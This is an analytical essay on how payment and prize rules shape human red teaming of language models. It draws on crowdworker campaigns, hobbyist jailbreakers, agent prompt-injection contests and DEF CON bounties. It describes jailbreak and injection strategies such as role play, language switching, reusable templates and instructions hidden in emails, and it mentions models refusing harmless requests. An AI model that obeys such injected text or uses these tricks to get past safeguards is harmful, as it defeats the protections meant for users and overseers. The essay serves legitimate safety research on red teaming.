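In a 2008 experiment that Erat and Gneezy describe in an erratum, Kachelmeier and colleagues paid people for the quantity of their work, its creativity or the product of the two. According to Sarrazin, paying for the product reduced total output and did not increase creativity compared with paying for quantity alone. The samples were small, but the result resembles that of the chatbot experiments, where pay depended on harassment multiplied by novelty and only harassment changed.

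Paying for quantity may also take time to show benefits. In *The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time*, Williamson and colleagues (2014) brought participants back ten days after the paid stage of an experiment. People who had been paid for quantity showed no creative advantage at first, but produced more highly creative work when they returned. If red teamers respond similarly, testing them in a single session would underestimate the effect of a pay rule, and it could be worth inviting people back even if their first attacks were ordinary.

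### When competition helps

Competition for money reduced creativity in Erat and Gneezy's puzzle experiment. One third of the participants competed in pairs, where the person with the higher creativity rating earned $4 per point and the other earned nothing. Their ratings were 0.69 points lower than those of the third who weren't paid for creativity. The remaining third earned $2 per point without competing, and their ratings were 0.32 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. Both paid groups spent longer on their puzzles than the unpaid group, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Erat and Gneezy think people choked under pressure.

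Paying for creativity also narrowed the spread of ratings, which may matter more to a red teaming campaign than the average. The variance was about 2.7 without this pay and about 1.2 with either form of it. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 14 per cent of the puzzles made without pay for creativity would score above 8, compared with 3 per cent of those paid by the point and 1 per cent of those in the competition. A campaign looking for a rare failure depends on exceptional attempts and would gain little from making weak ones more uniform.

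Other experiments disagree about competition. Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke found that tournaments improved both routine and creative work. They tested over a thousand people, as Erat and Gneezy note in another erratum. ZEW, where two of the three researchers worked, also reports a significant gain in both kinds of task. An unconditional pay rise improved only the routine work, which suggests that a higher flat fee might produce more attacks without making them more inventive. *How do Incentives Affect Creativity?* (Eckartz and colleagues, 2012) compared a flat fee, pay in proportion to performance and a tournament in a word task. It found very small effects, and differences in skill explained most of the variation.

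The number of acceptable answers may partly explain this conflict. Bradler and colleagues asked people for as many unusual uses of an object as possible, so extra effort could add to the list. Erat and Gneezy's participants could submit only one puzzle. Sarrazin also describes a 2020 study by Kachelmeier and colleagues in which pay reduced performance on problems with a single solution but improved creativity when the same problems allowed several. Red teaming usually allows many answers, so the results more favourable to pay are more relevant to it, although searching for one universal jailbreak (an attack strategy that works across most or all of a set of forbidden questions) is closer to the puzzle task.

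The amount of competition also matters. Sarrazin reports that Gross, in *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), found that work was most original under moderate competition and less original under either none or a great deal. Baer and colleagues found that creativity increased as competition between groups went from low to moderate, then levelled off. Both results fit the theory that a few rivals can encourage people to search, while many make searching seem hopeless. Neither result gives a number of competitors that an organiser could use for red teaming.

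### Grants, suggestion schemes and bug bounties

Evidence from real workplaces covers longer periods and larger rewards, but people usually choose their own conditions or earn them through past success. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists with long research grants that tolerated early failure with scientists on shorter grants. Sarrazin cites the study as evidence that long horizons encourage exploration and make highly creative ideas more likely. Ederer and Manso point out that data of this kind may reflect other differences between the groups. A scientist with years of funding also has time to recover from a failed project, unlike a crowdworker with half an hour.

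A field experiment by Gibbs and colleagues is closer to a bounty programme. A large technology company offered some employees rewards for ideas about improving its products and processes. In Sarrazin's account, the rewards brought in more participants and better ideas, but each participant submitted fewer, so the total stayed the same. If a red-teaming campaign followed the same pattern, organisers who counted only reports would conclude that the money had no effect.

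New finds became rarer as Mäntylä and Itkonen added testers, as they did in the bug bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied. When each student tested for two hours, the first found more than seven defects, while the tenth added about one new defect on average. But adding a new tester still uncovered more new defects than giving an existing tester several extra hours. A bounty programme may therefore gain more from attracting newcomers than from persuading regular participants to stay, provided it can handle the duplicate reports.

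### What changes when people attack a language model

The experiments appear to conflict on whether rewarding people for how much they produce makes their work more original. In the lemonade game, a share of all the profits kept people close to a known method, while in Sarrazin's word task, prizes for the groups with the most ideas increased originality. The likely reason is that the lemonade sellers started with a proven recipe and could earn more by selling the same drink again, while Sarrazin's groups had no such recipe and had to think of another clue pair to earn another point.

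Red teamers are usually in the same position as the lemonade seller, because successful attacks are public and a tester paid for each one can fill an hour with slight variations on them. Paying by quantity would probably encourage originality only if repeats earned nothing, so the organisers would have to decide what counts as a repeat. That is easier than setting a payment for every degree of novelty, and testers can understand a rule such as "the manager story no longer counts" much more easily than a novelty score of 0.37.

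Red teamers also get feedback faster than people doing most of these tasks. A puzzle designer learns what the judges think after the work is over, while a red teamer usually sees within seconds whether an attack has worked. Red teamers therefore lose less time on a failed idea, which should encourage them to try more ideas. But because the model's replies are partly random, they may abandon good ideas too soon. A strategy that works 40 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of failing three times in a row. Testers also can't tell from the reply whether anyone else has found the same failure, so they learn whether an attack worked much sooner than whether it was new.

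The difference in length between the tasks is the hardest to allow for. The chatbot experiments took most people little more than half an hour. The lemonade sellers could test 20 combinations in an hour, whereas the people drawing stereotypes out of a model made about four attacks each in 45 minutes. Paying only for the second half of such a session would leave time for perhaps two unpaid attempts. The shortest time in the jEdit experiment was two hours. Erat and Gneezy compared ten minutes with an hour, but most people given the hour handed in their puzzle in less than twenty minutes.

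## Crowdworkers paid by the task and hobbyists paid nothing

Records of real red-teaming campaigns show what people attack when they can choose their own methods and stop when they like. Some also show how people exploit pay rules, because organisers have changed the rules after seeing how workers responded.

### Four versions of one task

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost made several such changes in *Beat the Machine* (2011). They were testing two classifiers that detected web pages with hate speech or adult content, one for each, so that advertisers could avoid those pages. They wanted to find pages that a classifier got wrong with high confidence, which they called "unknown unknowns" because nobody would think to check them.

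Reading pages at random is a slow way to find such errors. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech, so if a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page it had labelled harmless. The researchers therefore paid Mechanical Turk workers to search for errors. Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misjudged. Separate reviewers, whom the researchers trusted, decided whether the classifier was wrong.

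In the first version, workers waited a few minutes to a few hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were searching in the right places. The researchers then showed them the classifier's decision immediately and gave them provisional points, which were converted to money once a judge confirmed the error.

The second version had two new problems. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some also cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming the classifier was wrong about them. In the third version, the researchers made each kind of error a separate task. If the task was to find hateful pages the classifier had missed, the software could immediately reject any page the classifier had clearly flagged.

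The fourth version changed the bonus so that workers earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was almost certain of its wrong answer, and less if it was unsure. They also earned a little for pages it judged correctly but with low confidence.

This bonus was similar to a novelty bonus, but it compared each error with what the developers could easily have found by checking the classifier's least confident decisions, not with other workers' submissions. Someone who found one type of hateful page that the classifier missed could therefore earn the full bonus again with a similar page. A language model has no equivalent score for how harmless its reply is, although a separate program that screens its replies might have one.

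### Why the error rates don't isolate the effect of pay

To judge the results, the researchers compared the workers' submissions with a sample of pages that student interns inspected:

| Classifier | Errors among pages submitted by workers | Errors among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

The errors the workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had labelled an objectionable page harmless with 100 per cent confidence, whereas in most of the sample's errors it was only narrowly wrong.

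The bonus may have helped, but its effect can't be measured from this comparison because the two groups also differed in who they were and what they did. The paid workers searched the web for pages, while the interns inspected pages that Attenberg and colleagues had sampled. The sample contained equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores, and the researchers note that they could have found more errors by taking more pages from the low bands.

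The percentages also have different bases. Workers saw the classifier's decision before they submitted a page, so the 27 per cent excludes pages they tried but did not submit. To isolate the effect of the bonus, the researchers would have needed a second group of Mechanical Turk workers doing the same search for a flat fee.

It is also unclear how many different failure modes the workers found. The researchers trained a new classifier on the workers' errors, and it learned clear patterns from them. It performed poorly on the errors from the sample, so the workers had evidently found a different kind of error. The researchers concluded that the workers had discovered whole areas that the original classifier missed, but the same patterns would appear if a few workers had each submitted many similar pages.

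*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), a later experiment, varied the information workers had instead of their pay. It gave Mechanical Turk workers a simple rule that approximated how a classifier made its confident decisions. One such rule might be that a film review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. The workers then had to rewrite a review so that it still fitted the rule but was negative.

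After subtracting the cost of the workers' actions, this method scored between 32 and 69 per cent higher than a purely automatic search on three sets of texts. Without the rules, workers did much worse on every set except film reviews, where the rules described the classifier poorly. The researchers had removed some of the classifiers' training data to make sure there were errors to find, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result supports Walter's suggestion that red teamers need guidance on where to look.

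### What Anthropic's crowdworkers did

The best-documented case of red teaming paid by the task is the campaign in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 workers made 38,961 attacks on twelve versions of an AI assistant. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Their instructions were to make the assistant behave badly, be creative, avoid obvious profanity and describe their plan before each attack. Afterwards, they rated about 35 per cent of their own attacks as successful.

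Some workers reused a template, such as a request for an insulting term for a certain group that began with a certain letter, and changed the group and the letter each time. Twenty groups and 26 letters would make 520 attacks, enough for 104 paid tasks of five attacks each, which would earn at least $780. At the lower rate of $7.50 a task, a worker who spent half an hour on five careful conversations earned $15 an hour, while one who finished five template attacks in ten minutes earned $45 an hour.

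Anthropic's researchers attribute these templates to the pay structure. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by offering some workers a different pay rule, and they don't report how many attacks used templates. They warn people who use the data that many of the attacks are redundant.

Pay per task can encourage more repetition than pay per success. Testers paid per success repeat an attack only while it works, but Anthropic's workers, who were paid per task, could repeat one that never worked and still earn the full fee.

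A bonus for success would have been hard to award fairly, however, because many bonuses would have depended on who judged the conversation. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was low (kappa = 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 for a yes-or-no rating).

About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The data therefore mostly reflect the ideas of those 50 people. Mäntylä and Itkonen's results suggest that Anthropic might have found more failure modes by recruiting more people and limiting how many tasks each could do, although it would have had to train more beginners.

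Despite its size, the data set lacked at least one important class of attack. While testing the models informally, Anthropic's own staff got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character. They called these roleplay attacks, and the released data contained none of the successful ones they had found.

Pay is only one possible reason for the gap. The staff found these attacks on a model trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, and the attacks exploited its eagerness to help. Only a fifth of the crowd's attacks were on models of this type. The workers didn't know which type they were attacking, but the staff knew how the model had been trained.

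The crowdworkers also made no attacks involving code, although the models were trained partly on code. The researchers point to the lack of specialists and to the instructions, which didn't mention code because the researchers wanted to leave people free to be creative. A different pay rule would probably not have helped workers who didn't know the assistant could write programs.

### What the enthusiasts did

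In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They identified 12 strategies, which already included role play. Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, though some worked on professional red teams or in related research. Besides acting out of curiosity and for fun, many wanted to show that the models' safeguards were weak before companies relied on them. Others hoped to be hired or enjoyed the attention. One person's post about a playful request to ChatGPT reached about 100,000 people.

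Most of the recreational red teamers spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and occasionally a whole day if they planned to write about it. One described starting with an idle question and getting "trapped for an hour or two". Nobody was paying them to move on to the next conversation, so they could keep working on a difficult idea for as long as it interested them.

New strategies spread through Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and private group chats. One interviewee thought the whole scene might be a dozen active people on Twitter who adopted or changed one another's ideas. Members of one professional team started with methods from academic research but went back to collecting techniques from Twitter.

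This sharing let people build on a discovery within days, but it also encouraged them to repeat what was already popular. Most interviewees had no organised record of their attacks, and the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots and posts, so people could easily rediscover something without knowing it had been found before.

The 35 techniques in the catalogue range from changing the language or format of a request to persuasion, imaginary worlds and fiction. Some are simple, such as starting a fresh conversation or asking the model for ideas. Individual techniques often stopped working when developers updated a model, though the broader strategies lasted longer. These updates gave people a regular reason to look for new techniques, just as repairing the bot made searching more worthwhile in the shop example.

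The enthusiasts' goals were often much less original than their methods. They treated certain forbidden requests as games, such as getting the model to explain tax evasion or how to raise the dead, and looked for new strategies to win. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers example topics and asked for one topic per attack, which encouraged them to vary the topic rather than the strategy. A worker could cover five topics in five conversations and still use the same strategy in each. The crowdworkers would therefore do better than the enthusiasts on a count of topics but probably worse on a count of strategies.

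The catalogue cannot show how often the enthusiasts repeated themselves. Inie and colleagues wanted to map the range of methods, so they counted a technique that one person mentioned the same as one that everybody used. A popular prompt that an enthusiast sent a hundred times would still appear as one technique.

### What later studies of practice add

Interviews since 2025 suggest that a salary removes the reason to rush but doesn't necessarily lead people to explore. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed practitioners in China, some of whom worked from lists of banned words. One outside expert had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. The expert said a manager told testers to use their imaginations because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. The testers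 were therefore meant to find new strategies for harms that somebody else had listed.

The manager's rule is a cheap alternative to a novelty bonus, but it assumes developers have fixed every published attack. If they haven't, the testers will miss failures that anyone could look up online and exploit. It would be safer to run the published attacks first, with software where possible, and then tell testers which ones no longer count.

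Some employers also discouraged testers from finding too much. One tester recalled the boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the team should let the defenders win. Another team was ordered by its leaders to stop its attacks after it found a serious flaw in a weather prediction system. Working closely with developers could also narrow testers' ideas. One researcher said that testers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for faults suggested by that training. Such knowledge can evidently help too, since Anthropic's staff had similar inside knowledge and found an attack that the crowd had missed.

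Some attacks required repetition. One tester who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation used ChatGPT to rewrite a few good examples into many variants, and the rest of the team adopted the method. These variants resemble the crowdworkers' templates, so organisers who find many similar attacks should ask what the attacks were for before blaming the pay.

Beginners also use known attacks to learn. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, participants struggled at first but developed more sophisticated strategies after their first success. One described repeatedly returning to the hint template and trying similar prompts before working out how to use personal experience. Participants said they would have liked to see other people's successful attacks. They earned a fixed amount for the session, so the participant who kept returning to the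 template had no financial reason to do so.

Researchers have different incentives. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks, most of them doctoral students. Some became interested after seeing ordinary users share successful attacks online, and others wanted to improve technical methods. One, trained in machine learning, disliked work that consisted of rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology. Nineteen of the 22 focused on single-message attacks. Failures that appear only in long conversations may therefore get less attention, even from people whose careers depend on original research.

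Old attacks also last because researchers reuse them. Ten of the interviewees worked with existing collections, and the study lists Anthropic's among four that are widely used. Several warned that a large collection may contain many prompts that differ by only a few words. If a researcher tests a new model on the 2022 data without removing near-duplicates, a few prolific workers' habits could strongly influence the result.

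### Rival explanations for the contrast

It is tempting to conclude that pay per task made the crowdworkers repetitive and that freedom from pay made the enthusiasts inventive. But the two groups differed in many other ways:

| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Inie and colleagues' interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations for most | None for most, though some were professionals |
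| Usual time per attack | Six minutes or less on average | 15 minutes to an afternoon |
| Choice of model | Assigned at random | Their own |
| How they joined | Took a paid task | Active in online discussions, or recommended by someone who was |
| Evidence about their attacks | Logged conversations | Interviews and demonstrations |

The templates are the best evidence that pay mattered, because they let workers finish tasks faster and so earn more. An enthusiast who posts the same trick with one word changed will probably get little attention. Attention may therefore work somewhat like a reward for the first report, even though no one formally checks for duplicates.

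Paid workers can also enjoy the task. Anthropic's crowdworkers generally liked it and wanted to make AI less harmful. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisers offer fixed pay or prizes, while others appeal to people's wish to contribute to AI safety.

Skill probably explains part of the difference. Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in online discussions, and their interviewees included machine learning engineers, research scientists and a penetration tester, someone hired to break into computer systems. Anthropic didn't know what expertise its crowdworkers had, but some were much better than others at getting harmful replies, even under the same pay rule. Inie and colleagues also describe a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues. Participants without technical training could break language models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more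 highly tended to succeed more often.

At ten conversations an hour, the 50 most prolific crowdworkers would have spent about 60 hours each on the campaign, three times as long as the professionals in *Render Before Reading*. This makes a shortage of time a weaker explanation. They had enough time in total to look for new strategies, but they would have earned nothing extra for spending another hour on one conversation. Pay per task can therefore make each attack short even when the organisers set no deadline.

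The models also changed. ChatGPT, whose refusals gave people an obvious obstacle to get round, came out after Anthropic had finished collecting its data. More than half of the crowdworkers' attacks were on models whose only protection was a set of example conversations showing good behaviour, and these models were not significantly harder to break than models without that protection. A simple request might succeed, so workers had less need for an elaborate strategy.

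Self-selection affects both who takes part and which attacks are recorded. Hobbyists can stop when they get bored, but crowdworkers may continue for the money, and their dull attacks end up in the data. The interviews also left out people who tried a few well-known prompts and lost interest. If researchers had logged every attack the public made on ChatGPT in its first two months, they might have found even more repetition than in Anthropic's data.

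The records give fairly good reason to think that pay per task encourages templates, but they don't show that unpaid people find more new failures. Anthropic's released data could help test the first point. It gives an anonymous worker number for each attack and labels whether the worker came from Mechanical Turk or from Upwork, where Anthropic paid by the hour, so researchers could count the templates in each group. If the hourly workers used templates just as often, pay per task would be a less likely cause. If they used them less, the reason might still be the kind of people who work through Upwork. The data also includes only 17 Upwork workers, so one or two unusual ones could change the result.

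## Prize competitions

Organisers of public competitions give every entrant the same targets and announce in advance what will earn points or money. These competitions have produced far more attacks than the controlled experiments, and several organisers have published records of what entrants did.

### Points for each target

The largest public competition up to that time ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by Gray Swan. As Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. Entrants tried to make 22 models produce 44 forbidden behaviours, such as revealing another patient's medical records. About 62,000 of the attacks (3.4 per cent) succeeded. The organisers released the behaviours in four weekly waves.

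Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the page of official rules, divides the $171,800 in prizes as follows:

| Prize | Total | How entrants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Total breaks | $86,000 | A high rank by number of targets broken, in a wave or overall |
| Quantity | $45,000 | A share of the pool for each target broken |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for being first to break every behaviour in a wave on one model |
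| Over-refusals | $10,000 | A high rank for finding harmless requests that a model refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new entrants to succeed |

A target was one behaviour on one model, and each entrant could score it only once. Using the same strategy on another target still earned full credit, so an entrant whose manager story worked on every target could have scored over 900 points with that story alone. Only the over-refusal prize required each person's submissions to differ meaningfully from one another.

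This rule should encourage entrants to find one general strategy and reuse it across targets, and some clearly did. Zou and colleagues compared the embeddings of successful single-message attacks and found groups of nearly identical texts that had worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One template needed only the forbidden request changed, and a single message built on it worked for 58 per cent of behaviours on one of Google's Gemini models and 33 per cent on Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers say that most attacks were tailored to a particular target, but tailored wording can still use an old strategy.

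Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Entrants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

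The researchers found five groups of successful attacks whose wording barely changed between scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For two models, successes began to come faster at about the time entrants discovered widely applicable templates. This is the pattern to expect if people search for a good strategy and then reuse it.

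The researchers compared at least 2,679 successes, and only 117 of them were in the five groups. That count understates reuse, because two versions of the same strategy, one written for an email scenario and one for a coding scenario, could easily fall below the similarity threshold.

The most successful strategies were also familiar. In the 2026 contest, the strategy with the highest success rate was text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which Zou and colleagues had already listed among common strategies in 2025. Earlier research had widely discussed the next two. New strategies may still have appeared unnoticed. Dziemian and colleagues used software to condense nearly 1,000 clusters of strategies into a short list, then checked it by hand and cut it to 27, a process that could easily drop a strategy only one person used.

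Awarding points per target also rewards breaking an easy model as much as breaking a difficult one. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. An entrant could earn a point by breaking Qwen with a simple attack that would reveal little about stronger models. Paying more for breaking resistant models would give entrants a better reason to look for other kinds of attack.

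### When speed decides the money

Gray Swan broke ties in the 2025 challenge by speed. The top five entrants each broke 924 targets (Gray Swan, 2025), apparently the maximum for 44 behaviours on 21 models. Speed therefore decided who received $2,000 for first place and who received $1,000 for fifth.

Being early was worth much more than that. The entrants in fourth and fifth place broke the same number of targets, but fourth won about $8,000 and fifth about $2,700, excluding the prizes for overall rank. The over-refusal and newcomer prizes could explain at most $600 of this gap. The rest must have come from prizes that depended on timing, such as the rankings for each wave and the first-break bounties.

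Competing on speed should favour known attacks, as it did in the shop example. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft collected remarks for Gray Swan from two of the top five competitors, and these fit the prediction. One called the competition a race and said the winning prompts were not best practice but were good enough to fool a leading model.

The other entrant had a general approach that worked on every model except two versions of Claude. They spent several hours rewording it for one target, then tried a different approach and succeeded in ten minutes. By then, they could earn no more points by using the general approach on the other models, so they needed a new one to add to their score. Awarding points per target may therefore encourage people to reuse one strategy first and explore others only when they reach targets where it fails. The hours spent rewording also suggest that people may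 keep using a familiar method long after it has stopped producing results.

The first-break bounty went to whoever reached a set of targets first by any strategy, including a well-known attack. In *Gray Swan AI*, an entrant in one of the company's earlier contests recalled that prizes for first breaks had made everyone race to break as many models as possible. The 2025 version might also have encouraged some persistence, because breaking only eight of a wave's nine behaviours earned no bounty.

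These are the recollections of three people, two of them among the best in the field. A stronger test would compare attacks from the first hours of each wave with attacks made after the bounties ran out. If speed discourages exploration, the early attacks should use fewer strategies, even when the same people wrote both sets.

### Preset challenges in fifty-minute seats

DEF CON's public exercise in 2023 gave people much less time, with each session lasting 50 minutes. The organisers planned 20 sessions of about 150 people, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. Entrants picked challenges from a board and earned points for completing them. AI Village, which organised the event, said the points were meant to encourage testing for a wide range of harms. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

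The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations, or about eight each. All 21 challenges attracted some interest, but people held 2,350 conversations to extract a hidden credit card number and only 191 to show that a model treated minority and majority groups inconsistently. The points spread people across the list, but the organisers had written it in advance, so the conversations covered harms they had already thought of.

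Two of the challenges resemble a choice between known and new attacks. One asked people to get a harmful reply by copying a known prompt injection, a text written to override a model's instructions, and it attracted 643 conversations. The other asked for a harmful reply without using any technique described on a handout, and it attracted 678, so people were about as willing to try the second challenge as the first.

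Using the handout to define known attacks was a simple way to reward novelty, because everyone could see what no longer counted. It was also a weak standard, because an attack could be well known online and still be missing from the handout. The counts include failed conversations, so they measure what people tried rather than what they found.

The strategies that worked best were already familiar. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary of the organisers' later report, which lists role play, requests for stories and speaking with authority among the most successful. The enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed had been using role play at least seven months before the challenge.

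AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* recommends limiting the number of turns in easier challenges to increase exploration, arguing that a person limited to single messages would have to try twelve different things instead of working towards one result over twelve turns. Conversations at the event averaged 10.29 turns, and accepted ones averaged 8.68. But a person limited to single messages could send twelve versions of the manager story, and a strict limit would rule out failures that appear only in long conversations. The organisers had used single-turn challenges at two smaller events, but the recap does not compare how varied the attacks were across these events.

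The event also can't show how a 50-minute limit affects results, because some people queued for another turn. JD Supra's *DefCon Chronicles* repeats a report that the three winners did this. If so, the highest scores came from people who had more than 50 minutes.

### Reports judged for significance

In 2024, DEF CON replaced the preset challenges with an open-ended bounty. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The entrants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. A panel that included some of the authors judged whether each problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model's documentation.

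Judging submissions on their significance should encourage people to look for systematic failures instead of collecting jailbreaks, but at first most submissions tried to get past the model's safeguards. The panel's most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave an example of a known failure mode without showing a systematic flaw. The entrants had received little guidance. The safety filter was also more permissive than the panel expected, which made jailbreaks easier.

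On the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The $50 bounty brought in so many single jailbreaks that the panel had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day.

The prices help explain why. At $50 each, ten jailbreaks earn $500 in 100 minutes if each takes ten minutes, so a systematic report pays better only if it takes less time than that. A report is also riskier, because the panel may reject it after a red teamer has spent hours on it. Paying for 200 jailbreaks would have used up the whole prize fund.

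Even so, the small bounty seems to have kept some people involved. McGregor and colleagues describe one entrant, a security engineer, who began with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. He earned some bounties of $50 each, was frustrated again when the panel stopped paying bounties for jailbreaks, and discussed his work with the judges several times. He later won two $500 bounties and $1,000 for the best body of work. In total he earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

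In the paper's assessment, he would not have persisted without both the early payments and the higher standard that followed. This gives some support to paying for partial progress, provided there is a limit on how often one kind of attack can earn the payment. But the judges' advice may have mattered as much as the money, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

### How one winner chose what to attack

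CSET published an account of the event by the winner of the prize for best single submission. The winner also began with a jailbreak, as they did with any new model. Direct requests failed, but switching between languages worked. The report earned a bounty after the judges asked for more statistics.

On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges struggled to grade other languages. This ruled out the winner's first strategy for a reason unrelated to its novelty. The new tier for systematic flaws also confused the winner, who asked an organiser to explain it. Afterwards, the winner stopped trying to break the safeguards and looked for gaps in the model card.

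The card had no information on whether the model was suitable for legal advice. The winner remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for research, and asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and OLMo invented their contents. After finding eight prompts that worked reliably, the winner was tempted to continue, but the model's slow replies made it hard to develop new ones.

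A judge then explained that the larger bounty required 20 different prompts, so the winner wrote another 12 by asking about other invented documents. Here the pay rule encouraged repetition after the discovery, with good reason, because 20 prompts were better evidence of a systematic failure than eight, which might have been a lucky selection. The winner could have spent that time looking for a second flaw, although the slow model had already made that less attractive.

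How new the finding was depends on what it is compared with. The organisers added a warning to the model card, so the finding was new to that document. But lawyers had already submitted cases invented by chatbots to courts, and McGregor and colleagues note that other documentation, which entrants had not seen, already ruled out using OLMo for legal advice. The panel paid for mismatches between the model and its published description, so a well-known failure mode could qualify.

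### Where familiar tricks stopped working

A contest with a fixed list of puzzles can show how much known techniques can achieve. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed ten days of play in September 2025 on eleven challenges, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. Half of these solvers got their first solution within about 19 minutes of starting a challenge.

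Of the 217 active participants, 213 solved the introductory challenge and only 74 solved the final one. The first figure is high partly because the researchers counted people as active only if they had solved at least one challenge, but the drop is still large. The researchers attribute the early successes to widely known techniques, such as disguising the format of a request, and the later failures to defences that took several steps to defeat.

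Difficulty seems to have affected more and less successful players differently. All 124 players who solved at least ten challenges attempted the final one, and 73 of them succeeded. Of the other 93, only 46 attempted it and one succeeded. In the shop example, weakening the known attack makes it worthwhile to search for a new one sooner. Here, stronger defences weakened known attacks but also made new ones much harder to find.

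The contest's records contain solutions rather than strategies, so they can't show whether those 73 players invented anything. The contest did allow new methods, because the organisers checked only whether a player had reached the goal. Some players solved the final challenge without a feature that the intended solution used.

*SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, compares attempts to extract a secret phrase in English and Khmer. Success took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while one simple question worked immediately in Khmer. The Khmer weakness is important to know about, but an entrant who discovers it has little reason to work on the English version if both earn the same points.

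### Why the rules are hard to compare

None of these competitions had a control group, and the entrants chose to take part. A few experts can also have a large effect on the results. In the 2025 agent challenge, the top ten of almost 2,000 entrants accounted for at least 14 per cent of the targets broken. A different prize might have attracted ten other people and changed the range of attacks, even if it had no effect on how anyone worked.

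The agent challenge also applied several rules at once. One early success could improve an entrant's rank, earn a share of the quantity pool and help to win a first-break bounty, so we can't tell from the records which of these the entrant was pursuing. Similar attacks may not be a result of the prizes either. Dziemian and colleagues point out that people may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques.

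Organisers could separate these effects by randomly assigning entrants to two leaderboards with equal prize money, one of which stops paying for a strategy after its first few uses. The 2025 challenge had more than the roughly 1,060 entrants that a trial based on the first novelty experiment would need, although such uneven results would make an effect harder to detect. Its ban on sharing attacks until 30 days after the event would help stop the two groups from learning from each other. Money need not be an obstacle, since Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026.

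Comparing one event with another is much less reliable. DEF CON entrants made 6,384 submissions in 2023 and 200 in 2024, but the 2024 event had fewer than a quarter as many people, required written reports and used a different model. Feffer and colleagues found that even when two exercises test the same system for the same kind of harm, their instructions may have almost nothing in common.

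## Expert sessions and bounty programmes measured in hours

Published records of competitions rarely show how long each entrant worked, but several bounty programmes and expert teams have recorded or estimated working time, mostly while looking for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak can take a skilled person a day or more to find, so these records give a better idea of what long efforts achieve than half-hour experiments do.

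### Anthropic's first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne to test a new defence for its Claude models. The defence used two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for Claude's replies, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions.

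Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen partly for their experience and the time they could commit. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and were blocked at least three times. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a version of Claude without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

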